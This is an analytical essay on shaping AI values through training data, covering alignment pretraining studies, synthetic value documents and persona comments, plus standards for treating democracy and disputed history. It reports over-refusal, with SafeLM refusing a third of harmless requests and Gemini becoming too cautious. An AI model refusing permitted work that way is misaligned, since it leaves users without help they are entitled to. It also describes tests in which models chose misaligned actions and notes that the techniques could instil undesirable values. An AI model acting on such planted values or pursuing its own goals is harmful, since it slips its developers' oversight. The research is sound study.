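*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined text about AI itself. In this research, an aligned system acts as its developers intend, for instance by not deceiving them or seeking power. Many articles and stories on the web describe AI systems that do the opposite, and Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn from such text how an AI assistant is likely to behave.

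Researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction that language models had written for the purpose. The documents added for one model showed AI systems behaving badly, and those added for the other showed them behaving well. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

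The team then gave each model questions with two actions to choose from, such as building a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
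| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first column makes the method look better than it is, because for each question the added text included about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and made the right choice. The second column is better evidence, since the team wrote no documents for those questions. Both columns come from short multiple-choice questions, and choosing the right option is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

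The effect lasted through ordinary post-training. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of good behavior chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. It lost a few points on capability tests. A model trained on the good examples only in the last 1% of its base training, with about a tenth as much added text, did almost as well after post-training as one trained on them throughout (15.2% against 13.2%). A developer could therefore add such text to a finished base model with little extra training.

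### Documents about animal welfare

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose a value that developers rarely train for, which made its effects easier to isolate. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents written by another language model. The documents presented animal welfare as something competent institutions naturally consider, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. They also described AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest as developing empathy for other species.

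A program assembled the instructions for each document from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas and 8 document types, and randomly picked which institution had supposedly confirmed the findings. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective. Applying this technique to history would teach values through invented scholarship, and a ministry could use it as easily as a charity.

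On a 26-question test about animals, the model trained on documents scored 77%, and one trained on a similar number of question-and-answer examples scored 40%. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the comparison does not show that documents are the better format. The lead also shrank with unrelated instruction training, to 47.9% versus 41.7% after 2,500 examples and 52.2% versus 51.7% after 5,000.

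Tice and colleagues had found that their effect lasted. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain the difference, because they added documents to a model that had already been post-trained, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models.

A model trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, than a control model trained on documents about urban density. This difference held up better than the other results and remained after later instruction training. However, the study was small, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

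The score also depended on which model wrote the documents. With identical templates, documents by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, against 38.4% for documents by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for those by Grok-4-Fast. Each figure comes from a single training run. If the differences hold up in repeated runs, a developer who has a language model write the documents gives up some control over the result.

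### Reflections inserted into web pages

The most ambitious experiment is *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), supervised by three of the five people who proposed model raising. It builds on the theory that a base model learns to imitate many personas, meaning speakers with consistent traits, values and style, and that post-training assembles the assistant from them. Minder and colleagues added a persona to the corpus that comments on other people's documents and expresses values they had chosen.

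A classifier first scores the museum's page about the founding of its republic for harmful content, on a scale from 0 to 5. The pipeline annotates every document that scores 3 or more, plus an equal amount of harmless text chosen at random. The page quotes a slur, so it could well score 3. If it scored lower, it would have roughly a 6% chance of being chosen.

A program then picks a random point in the page, rarely in the first fifth. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, receives the text up to that point, along with a model constitution and some guidelines, and writes a comment in the first person. The instructions require it to cite the article on hate speech for even a single slur, so it might write that the pamphlet's word for the minority was meant to place them below other citizens, and give the article's number. It cannot mention the voting ban if the passage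 on the ban comes after the chosen point.

The program inserts the comment at that point, after a marker that labels it as the assistant's. In training, the model learns to predict both the museum's words and the comment. In post-training, the same marker comes before the assistant's answers. This should lead the model to associate the assistant with the speaker whose comments appear throughout the corpus.

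The pipeline annotated 51.4 million documents this way, about 10% of the total. The comments average 53 tokens, or around 40 words, and make up 0.55% of the training text. To test whether timing matters, Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from the Olmo team's corpus.

| Version | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | No comments |
| Filtered | No comments, and no learning from documents scored as harmful |
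| Early | Comments throughout pre-training |
| Late | The same comments, only in mid-training |
| Early and late | Comments throughout, then again in mid-training |

All five versions then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers Qwen had written under the same constitution. Even the ordinary version therefore got some training in these values, so the experiment measures what the comments added.

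The two versions with early comments followed the constitution best and did best on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report the fabrication or keep the drug available to patients. The choices of the two early-comment versions put truthfulness and justice first, while the other three versions' choices favoured learning and creativity. Late comments were enough to make a model resist jailbreaks.

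The early version's advantage appeared mainly at the larger scale. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it chose the risky option in the dilemmas about 4 percentage points less often than the late version. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the gap was 19 points. The early version's lead over the ordinary version also grew, from about 2 points to 18. Minder and colleagues infer that small experiments may underestimate the method's effect.

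Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, though. The larger run had a bigger model, more text and about five times as many annotated documents, so any of these could be the cause. Both models are also far smaller than commercial ones. The team measured the probability that a model gave to each option, because models often hedged or refused when they could answer freely.

Tice and colleagues had found that late additions worked nearly as well as early ones. Differences between the tests may explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues used questions that closely resembled the added documents, and text from the end of training tends to strongly influence answers to such questions. The dilemmas that Minder and colleagues used were less like anything in the comments. Model size cannot explain the disagreement, since Tice and colleagues' models were more than twice as large.

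### Where the constitution came from

The constitution has 35 articles in six groups covering dignity, harm, honesty, relationships, wellbeing and governance. Minder and colleagues wrote it together with several AI agents and modelled it closely on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Members of the public had no part in writing it, though they have helped to draft some other constitutions.

Several articles take political positions. One supports human rights as set out in documents such as the Universal Declaration. Another requires respect for free elections and for checks and balances, and treats glorifying authoritarian seizures of power as a violation. A third supports judicial independence. Together they favour a democracy in which courts and rights limit what a majority can do.

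Other articles go further into ordinary party politics. They count antitrust policy and acknowledging "systemic disadvantage" as affirming good values, and they count dismissing climate harm as a violation. The constitution also condemns "content designed to destroy trust in legitimate institutions" without explaining who decides which institutions are legitimate, even though this is often in dispute in a country with a rigged election.

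The guidelines for the comments are more cautious. Where reasonable people disagree, a comment should "map the disagreement rather than take a side". Qwen would probably struggle to do this for the museum's page in 40 words. A comment would probably criticise the voting ban because it conflicts with the article on equality, leaving little room for the argument over whether to call the founding democratic.

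Six members of the team reviewed 83 trial comments and used their verdicts to tune a second language model, which judged the rest. Its accept-or-reject decisions matched the reviewers' about 80% of the time. The team used this judge to help select Qwen and refine its instructions, and Qwen then wrote the 51.4 million comments. The team's evaluations did not cover political slant, so any slant in Qwen's comments on China, elections or protest would have passed unnoticed into the model trained on them.

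### Adding, removing, rewriting and labelling

Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The filtered model that Minder and colleagues trained did no better on the dilemmas than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without examples of misconduct has no way to learn what to avoid. In support of this, they found that their model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text.

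Removal also depends on a classifier that may be wrong. When Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck documents with the highest harm score, it judged 61% of them benign. The classifier's typical mistakes included flagging safety data sheets and source code. A filter would have deleted all the benign documents, whereas an unnecessary comment does little damage.

Rewriting keeps a document's subject but changes the evidence in it. A safer version of the museum's page might leave out the slur, which shows how people spoke about the minority. Labelling keeps every word and marks harmful text so that developers can later steer the model away from it. But the label "harmful" does not distinguish a pamphlet that uses a slur from a museum page that quotes it.

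No experiment cleanly compares all four methods. The closest comparison is between the small models with inserted comments and SafeLM, a family of models whose developers combined filtering, rewriting, labels and added lessons. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, while the small models refused 13.6% to 17.2%. SafeLM had also trained on ten times as much text, and nobody can tell which part of its training made it so cautious.

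Inserting comments preserves the original text in full, which is an advantage for a historical record. The drawback is that a tenth of the texts then carry comments from a single commentator. In small-scale trials, third-person comments and neutral summaries did little to make a model follow the constitution, so the method seems to depend on the assistant judging the text in its own voice.

### Whether others can inspect and change the values

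Companies and their customers value a base model partly because they can tune it in many directions. Aydin and colleagues concede that a raised model might not adapt easily to very different purposes, but they argue that a base model without chosen values is less a neutral platform than a "loose gun". This is a fair point about safety, but it is less persuasive for a school system that wants to adapt an open model to its own constitution and history and finds that another country's researchers have already built in theirs.

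In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) object that model raising leaves open how anyone can check the values it conveys. They propose keeping some values in an explicit table outside the model, each with a priority. A program compares the possible actions at the highest priority where they differ. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth violates the protection of life (priority 100) and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks the lie higher and records that the lie violates truthfulness. If two actions violate the same values, the program reports that it cannot decide. An institution can give privacy more weight by changing one number, without retraining the model.

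The table is easy to inspect because it leaves out the hard part, which is judging whether an action is discriminatory or manipulative. Political disputes are usually about that judgment, and the program has to receive it as part of a description of the situation. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their guarantees hold only if this description is correct. They demonstrate the program on a few worked examples rather than with a language model.

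Minder and colleagues released their data, models and constitution, so critics can inspect the added text more simply, by searching the comments for any country or election. They could not do this with a commercial model whose developer kept the added text private. Brazilek and Tidmarsh warn that the same techniques can instil undesirable values. They call for audits of pre-training data and disclosure of such additions, and for more people to have a say in which values to encode.

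Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 106 models in *Do LLMs Have Values?* and described a "rigidity" in the models' values that instructions often fail to overcome. They also found that further training could shift preferences that instructions could not, so rigid values are hard to change but not permanent.

The added values have so far been hard to preserve. The animal-welfare lead disappeared after a few thousand examples. The early comments helped with the moral dilemmas only when post-training used answers in the same style, so a company that applied its own post-training to the base model might lose that benefit without noticing. Further training on chemistry lessons also weakened the values in every version, although the versions with early comments kept their lead.

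Researchers are working to make the values last. However, training that makes a value hard for a criminal to remove will also make it hard for a court, a parliament or a later developer to revise, even when they have good reasons. That may be acceptable for a rule against helping to build weapons, but it is much harder to accept for a judgement about a country's disputed founding, which historians may revise when new archives open.

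### What the experiments say about civic content

These experiments mostly test how AI systems behave or how they treat animals. In OpenAI's study, researchers changed eight topics together, including politics. None of the studies trained otherwise identical models on documents teaching different accounts of democracy, citizenship or a historical dispute and then compared the models' answers.

The controlled experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Waight and colleagues varied political text, but they used existing writing, not lessons written to teach a civic value. The documents on urban density came closest to such lessons, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh used them only as a control and measured the model's compassion rather than its views on housing.

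Minder and colleagues tested five articles, including one on democratic norms. For each article, they removed every post-training example that cited it and checked whether the model with early comments still cited it. The model still sometimes cited four of the articles, which shows that it had learned them in pre-training. It never cited the one on democratic norms.

The team attributes this to how rarely the comments cited that article. The pipeline selected documents for harms such as violence and abuse, and the list of common citations in Qwen's instructions does not include democratic norms. With so few relevant citations in the corpus, the result is weak evidence about whether the method can teach a civic value. A proper test need not be expensive. Brazilek and Tidmarsh needed only a few thousand documents and a small open model, and a university could repeat their study with two rival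 accounts of democracy.

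## Standards for treating democracy, diversity and disputed history

An experiment with two rival accounts of democracy could show how much each changes a model's answers, but not which one a model should learn. To decide that, a curator needs a standard, meaning a reason for keeping, removing or reweighting text that they could defend to someone who dislikes the result. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether a model should represent average opinion, expert judgement, democratic consensus, fundamental rights or the interests of the most vulnerable. These standards could lead to quite different corpora and assistants.

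Suppose a curator has 1,000 documents that explain democracy. In 700 of them, democracy means that citizens choose their government in competitive elections. In 200, it means that one party rules in the people's name, and in the other 100, that citizens meet in assemblies and decide directly. The documents are equally long and well written, so the curator can't use a quality filter to choose among the definitions.

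### Why the dispute over democracy continues

The philosophical idea of an essentially contested concept comes from *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956), which argues that some disputes about a word never end even though each side has respectable arguments. Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary bowling championship that has no points or referees. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters insist that it plays the game best. No general rule can decide between them because they disagree about what good bowling is.

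Gallie sets out five conditions that define a contested concept. The word is used to praise an achievement, the achievement has several parts, people can rank those parts differently, and what counts as success changes with circumstances. The fifth condition is that each side knows others dispute its use of the word and has some grasp of their criteria. Two further conditions distinguish a contested concept from a merely confused one. All sides must trace their use of the word to a shared model, which for democracy is the long history of revolts and reforms against inequality. Their competition must also plausibly help to develop what they all admire.

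Gallie lists three possible priorities for democracy: the majority's power to choose and remove governments, every citizen's equal chance of reaching office, and continuous participation in politics. The curator's 700 election documents fit the first, and the 100 assembly documents fit the third. The one-party documents are harder to place. Gallie thought it was confused to treat elections as an absolute requirement, because a society with a lot of equality and participation might respond to public opinion without any formal way to dismiss its government.

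Gallie's theory therefore doesn't exclude the one-party account outright, but it gives reasons to doubt that account where the ruling party bans its rivals. Official writers in such countries can ignore other people's criteria, and the ban ends the competition that was supposed to justify keeping the concept open. Gallie did not draw this conclusion, and was unsure whether competition over the word "democracy" improved anything or merely inflamed conflicts between nations.

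### Five ways to treat the same documents

The table shows one way to apply each standard. The percentages are each account's share of the training text. For the evidence row, suppose 120 of the one-party documents wrongly describe a country's elections as open to opposition parties, and 30 of the election documents wrongly claim that one-party states never hold elections.

| Standard | Competitive elections | One-party rule | Direct assemblies | What the curator or developer does |
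|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the record | 70% | 20% | 10% | Keeps everything as found |
| Balance the sides | 33% | 33% | 33% | Keeps everything and gives each account equal weight |
| Follow the evidence | 79% | 9% | 12% | Removes the 150 documents with false claims |
| Start from constitutional democracy | 70% | 20% | 10% | Keeps everything and trains the assistant to treat free elections as essential |
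| Represent and label | 70% | 20% | 10% | Keeps everything and records who wrote each document, where and when |

Three of the standards can produce the same mixture of text but different assistants, because they differ in labels or post-training.

### Reproducing the available record

A curator who keeps the original proportions of views in the training data doesn't have to decide who is right about democracy. Historians want archives to keep propaganda alongside constitutions for a similar reason. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a related goal, distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Such a model is useful for piloting a survey or studying the internet as a cultural artefact.

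The number of documents that give an account doesn't show how many people hold it. If 180 of the 200 one-party documents are lightly edited copies of the other 20, removing the copies cuts that account's share from 20% to about 2%. Either share could be described as reproducing the record, but both leave out people who couldn't publish.

*Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of a model called Delphi that gives moral judgements, argues that supposed neutrality tends to make the dominant view look normal. If a company then markets that view as neutral or objective, minorities lose further influence.

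A supporter of this standard can reply that the curator should correct the counts to match a real population. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general model such as ChatGPT should match, but do not settle the question. Weighting by the world's population would also require measuring what people really think in countries where they risk punishment for criticising the government. The available record is a much better guide to what a model should know than to what it should assert. A student who wants to understand why a government calls itself a people's democracy will need some of those 200 documents.

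### Balancing the sides

The best argument for balance is that it lets people who disagree trust the same source. Balance is also one way to meet a requirement for ideological neutrality, which means that a model should not favour one side of a political dispute. The White House imposed such a requirement on government contractors in July 2025.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a testable definition. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval an answer gets from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. The definition excludes an answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one among them with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. An evasive answer that both sides rate at 0.3 has no gap, but it is not neutral by this definition if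 another answer gets 0.6 from both.

Researchers asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 disputed policies, such as gun control and school vouchers. Some were ordinary answers from five models. GPT-5.4 also wrote one-sided answers and balanced answers, which gave each side a short paragraph. On average, the balanced answers scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with people who shared their position and below 0.5 with opponents. GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals.

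People's approval of a balanced answer was therefore less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer on their own side. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. Some people objected to the other side appearing at all, including one participant who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

These results are encouraging, but they cover only one country, and Stray and colleagues chose the policies because disagreements about them depend more on values than on facts. Approval also doesn't show that an answer is true. GPT-5.4 wrote the balanced answers when instructed to, so a developer can evidently get balanced answers without a balanced corpus.

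Balancing the corpus itself is more awkward. To give the three accounts of democracy equal weight, the curator has to use each assembly document seven times as often as each election document. The weights also depend on how the curator divides the accounts. Some election documents may say that the majority can do as it likes, and others that rights limit what it can do. If the curator counts these as separate accounts, there are four, and elections get half the weight instead of a third.

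Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no neutral point exists, because even a moderate position is a position and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Refusing to answer could prevent members of a minority from learning their rights, even though it looks fair. In response, the team draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, which lets developers compare approximations of neutrality by their drawbacks. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that refusals in the team's tests scored perfectly for safety but poorly for usefulness.

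Political philosophers have mostly argued about whether governments should be neutral between ways of life, but some of their distinctions also apply to curation. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates neutral intentions, neutral effects and neutral treatment. The developers of C4 may well have had no political aim in adopting a blocklist, but it still removed inoffensive pages about gay people. Neutral effects are too much to ask, since almost any rule helps some views more than others. Patten prefers neutral treatment, which means accommodating rival views equally even if they don't end up equally successful.

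A rule can apply to everyone and still not be neutral. Patten imagines a town that spends public money on a lacrosse facility and tells people who dislike lacrosse that they are welcome to take it up. A quality filter that rewards encyclopedic prose is open to the same complaint, because any village association is free to write that way but few do.

Critics have objected that supposedly neutral principles always contain particular values. Thomas Nagel, for example, objected that John Rawls's theory of justice seemed to assume an individualist idea of a good life. Patten accepts that neutrality rests on a value that is not itself neutral, which in Patten's version is that everyone should have a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. Neutrality then does not extend to views that would deny others that opportunity, so the one-party account could lose its third of the weight. Patten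 adds that the reason for neutrality applies differently to individuals than to governments, so a private developer may owe less neutrality.

### Following evidence and expert consensus

Balance would give equal space to some sides that are wrong. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so a neutral model may have to include worse information. A curator who follows the evidence avoids this problem.

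Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence is only suggestive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. For example, there is a correct answer to whether a country's law bans opposition parties, but there may be only reasonable answers to whether that country is a democracy.

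This limits what experts can settle. Most political scientists would probably treat competitive elections as a minimum for democracy, but Gallie called that claim confused, and a vote among specialists doesn't end a dispute about how to rank values. Expert consensus is also weak evidence in a country where historians can lose their jobs for dissenting. A developer who follows the evidence may also look partisan. In the experiment described earlier, training reward models to prefer true statements moved them politically to the left.

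Still, evidence can do more than correct dates and names. Gallie argued that a good argument can have force even for people it doesn't convert, and that a wavering person can change sides for good reasons. The one-party account usually includes the claim that citizens take part in government through the party. Researchers can check whether ordinary members ever change a decision. If members never do, the account fails by its own standard, and a curator can add that research without first deciding that only elections count.

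### Starting from a substantive commitment

If every standard contains values, a curator might as well state them. Many critics of neutrality, including Raz, defend perfectionism, the view that governments may promote ways of life they have good reason to think valuable. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* argues that a moderate form is compatible with liberal legitimacy and need not be unfair to any group. A developer could take a similar position on human rights or constitutional democracy.

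Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, offers a narrower commitment that requires less agreement about how to live. He observes that free societies always contain conflicting religious and moral doctrines, many of them reasonable. He argues that citizens who use political power over one another should therefore give reasons that others, as free and equal citizens, might reasonably accept. Rawls calls this the criterion of reciprocity and asks what reason could meet it and still justify slavery, a property qualification for voting or denying women the vote. By this test, an assistant could call the voting ban described on the museum's page unjust without adopting any party's programme.

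The criterion leaves room for disagreement, since Rawls allows a range of political views, including Catholic ideas of the common good when people express them in political terms. The election documents would mostly meet it, and so would assembly documents that protect basic rights. The one-party documents would not, because Rawls counts a doctrine as reasonable only if it accepts constitutional democracy.

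Applying Rawls's idea of public reason to training data raises two difficulties. First, Rawls meant public reason to guide judges, officials and candidates when they discuss fundamental questions. He explicitly excluded the media and the wider culture of civil society, where he thought discussion should be open, and a training corpus looks much more like that culture than like a court. Second, Rawls did not try to persuade people who reject constitutional democracy. A company that sells one model in a hundred countries would be applying a commitment to constitutional democracy to many people who never agreed to it. Gallie raised a similar worry in 1956, doubting that Western arguments about political liberties meant much to most Asians and Africans.

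The first difficulty mostly disappears if the commitment applies to what the assistant endorses and not to the corpus. Removing the 200 one-party documents would raise the share of election documents to 87.5%, but it would leave the model with less information about how some powerful governments describe themselves.

The second is harder to answer. Those documents express a ruling party's views, and the country's citizens may never have been free to say whether they agree, but that doesn't show that they would choose a foreign company's values instead. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that neither crowdsourcing, nor training on human feedback, nor a written constitution gives a model's morally controversial answers enough legitimacy. So even a good argument for a commitment may not settle who was entitled to adopt it.

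### Representing many views and saying who holds them

A developer can also have the assistant present several accounts and name their supporters. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. If a user asked what democracy means, such an assistant would describe elections, one-party rule and assemblies, and say who defends each. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier method needed several models.

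Gallie gives the best reason for doing so. People who recognise that a concept is contested can treat rival uses as having "permanent potential critical value" for their own, which should improve the quality of the argument. A commitment to democracy could also lead someone to this standard. Grabina (2023), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, summarises the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's argument that citizens need to hear more than one political voice, whether democracy consists mainly of voting or of discussion.

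Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Suppose a developer requires a minimum level of support and, because it has no survey, measures support by each account's share of the documents. A 5% minimum admits all three accounts of democracy. A 15% minimum keeps one-party rule, a state's official doctrine, but excludes the assemblies, a much older tradition of direct democracy. A 25% minimum leaves only elections. A low minimum also has drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues warn of long, tiring answers and of treating weak claims as equal to strong ones.

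Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they noted in 2024 that language models did this poorly. Labels on training documents can help if they contain facts that others can check. "Published by the ruling party in a country that bans opposition parties" gives a reader more information than "propaganda" and is harder to dispute. The developer also has to test whether the labels affect the finished assistant, since a model could learn a document's claims without connecting them to the document's author.

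Even if the corpus covers every account of democracy, an assistant can fail to convey them in conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that disagreement should stay visible when a user pushes back. If a user insists that one-party rule is the only real democracy and the assistant agrees to please them, including the other accounts in the corpus has made no difference to that user. *Justice After Identity* warns against summaries that smooth over real conflicts between views. For example, an assistant could truthfully say that all three accounts value the voice of the people, but omit that only one centres on voters' power to dismiss their government.

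### Three meanings of diversity

People who ask for diverse training data may want text by a wider range of writers, text with a wider range of views, or a model that treats diversity as good. A developer can achieve any one of these without the others.

In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024) focus mainly on whose writing and knowledge a model learns from. They note that text collected from the web leaves out people with little or no internet access, whom they put at 37% of the world's population. They give the hypothetical example of a Romanian boy who asks an AI system for a role model and gets Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's former dictator, because of his lasting impact on the country's history. More text by Romanians might well prevent such an answer. But a wider range of writers would not guarantee a range of opinions, since the 700 documents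 about elections could come from 60 countries and still all defend the same idea.

Three professors at one university could write for each of the three accounts, which would give a model a range of viewpoints from a very narrow set of writers. A corpus with a wide range of views on race and gender would also include writing by people who oppose diversity programmes.

Whether a model endorses diversity is a separate question from whether its training data is diverse, and depends heavily on post-training. A developer could train an assistant on a narrow corpus and then teach it to praise inclusion in every answer. OpenAI used 80 examples to teach GPT-3 to oppose discrimination, without adding any new authors to its pre-training data. A company that advertises its model's inclusive answers may therefore have done nothing to add the writers missing from its data. Critics who object to a model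 promoting diversity may not object to including more languages.

### Gemini's historical images

Google's Gemini app is the best-known example of diversity conflicting with historical accuracy. In February 2024 the company added a feature that generated pictures of people. Within weeks, users were sharing images of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms and of non-white American founders. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes images that often downplayed or omitted white people. On 22 February, Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

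The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan blamed two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become far too cautious and refused harmless requests.

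On this account, Google introduced the fault when it tuned the image feature, which it had built on a separate image model called Imagen 2. Raghavan did not blame the training data. Even if the underlying model had learned what German soldiers looked like in 1943, the tuning could have made the app produce something else. Google did not explain in detail how the tuning worked, and it had an interest in describing the problem as limited to one product. But the pattern fits its explanation, since a gap in the training data would be unlikely to cause the same kind of error across so many periods and countries. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised new product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing, according to Michigan Public (2024).

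The aim was reasonable for some requests. "A person walking a dog" doesn't specify ethnicity, so the developer has to choose some mixture of people, and copying the mixture in the training images is also a choice. There is no such choice in a request for the signatories of the American Declaration of Independence, because the record shows who they were. Other requests fall in between. A crowd in Roman London would have included people from distant parts of the empire, in proportions that nobody knows. A rule for such a feature therefore has to limit any preference about diversity to what the evidence leaves open.

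### Disputed facts, interpretations and emphasis

Arguments about history can concern what happened, how to interpret it or how much attention it deserves, and the same standard will not suit all three. On the museum's page, who could vote in the first election is a fact, calling the founding half democratic is an interpretation, and how much space the voting ban gets is a matter of emphasis.

Historians disagree about who set the Reichstag fire. The German parliament building burned on 27 February 1933, and the Nazi government used the fire as a pretext to suspend civil liberties. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch communist, at the scene. Many historians believe he acted alone, while others argue that Nazis were involved. In 2019 a German newspaper published a sworn statement from 1955 in which a former stormtrooper said he had driven van der Lubbe to the building and that it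 was already burning. Such evidence can change what historians think, so the right standard here is to follow the evidence rather than give both theories equal weight. Two theories can have equal numbers of supporters but very unequal support in the archives. An assistant should describe the dispute and how strong the evidence is, and its developer should expect to revise the assistant's answers.

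Historians agree on most of the facts about the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine, but they disagree about whether it was genocide. Several million people died, and Soviet policy, including the seizure of grain, did much to cause the deaths. Whether this was genocide depends partly on what Stalin's government intended and partly on how one defines the word. Ukraine and many other countries call it genocide, and Russia's government rejects the term. Saying who holds each view is especially useful here, because governments have political reasons for their positions.

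A curator should not treat the famine itself the same way. The Soviet government denied it for decades, and documents that repeat the denial belong in a corpus as evidence of what the government said, but an assistant that presented the denial as one of two reasonable views would misinform its users.

Disputes about emphasis are the hardest for a curator, because every sentence on both sides can be true. In August 2019 The New York Times Magazine published the 1619 Project, which put slavery and the contributions of Black Americans at the centre of the country's history. It proposed dating the nation's beginning to the arrival of enslaved Africans in Virginia in 1619 instead of the usual starting point, independence in 1776. Part of the resulting argument was factual. Several historians rejected the claim that colonists had sought independence to protect slavery, and the magazine later narrowed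 it to "some of the colonists". The correction did not settle how much emphasis slavery should receive in the country's history.

Evidence can show that slavery shaped American law and wealth, but not what share of a textbook it should fill. Curators of training data face the same problem, because deciding how often each document appears is a decision about emphasis. Keeping the existing proportions favours whatever earlier writers found important, and weighting topics equally requires somebody to choose the topics. A commitment to equal citizenship is a reason to spend more time on people whom older histories ignored, though it doesn't settle how much more. If a student asks for the American founding in 200 words, an assistant can mention both 1619 and 1776 and explain the disagreement, but it still has to put one of them first.

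## What AI companies decide and disclose

A developer's written rules partly determine whether its assistant puts 1619 or 1776 first. Several companies now publish such rules in a model specification, or model spec, which describes how their models should behave. A model constitution is one kind of model spec. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have had little independent guidance on writing these documents. The published rules mostly concern a model's answers, and companies disclose far less about the text their models learn from.

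### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new and old versions "philosophically and practically similar". The detailed examples in the October 2025 version are therefore probably still a good guide to what OpenAI wants.

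In that version, OpenAI (2025) instructs the model to give context on moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance, but to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. When a dispute has several sides, the model should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support can conflict. Suppose most people in the museum's country believe that the minority chose not to vote, while the archives show that the law barred them. Under OpenAI's separate rule for factual questions, the model should follow the archives. That rule doesn't determine how much space the model should give a popular but poorly supported view of whether the founding was democratic.

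OpenAI also counts refusing to discuss a polarising event as "itself a form of agenda". Its example is a question about the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI considers it unacceptable to refuse to answer, or to describe the square's monuments and national celebrations but leave out the 1989 massacre. It therefore treats an omission as a fault even when every sentence is true.

Another example shows how hard it is to write a neutral rule. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The answer OpenAI approves says yes and mentions honouring history and appreciating freedom. The answer it rejects adds that the day invites critical conversations about the nation's past, particularly for marginalised communities. OpenAI reasonably objects to lecturing someone who only wanted reassurance, but the approved answer is mildly patriotic rather than neutral.

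Objectivity is only a default. A developer who builds an app on OpenAI's model can instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the app's users may not know about the instruction. The company is stricter about its own products, and promises not to let customisation of ChatGPT for a particular country override objectivity, except where this "relates to legal compliance". A government with a law about how to describe its history might be able to use that exception.

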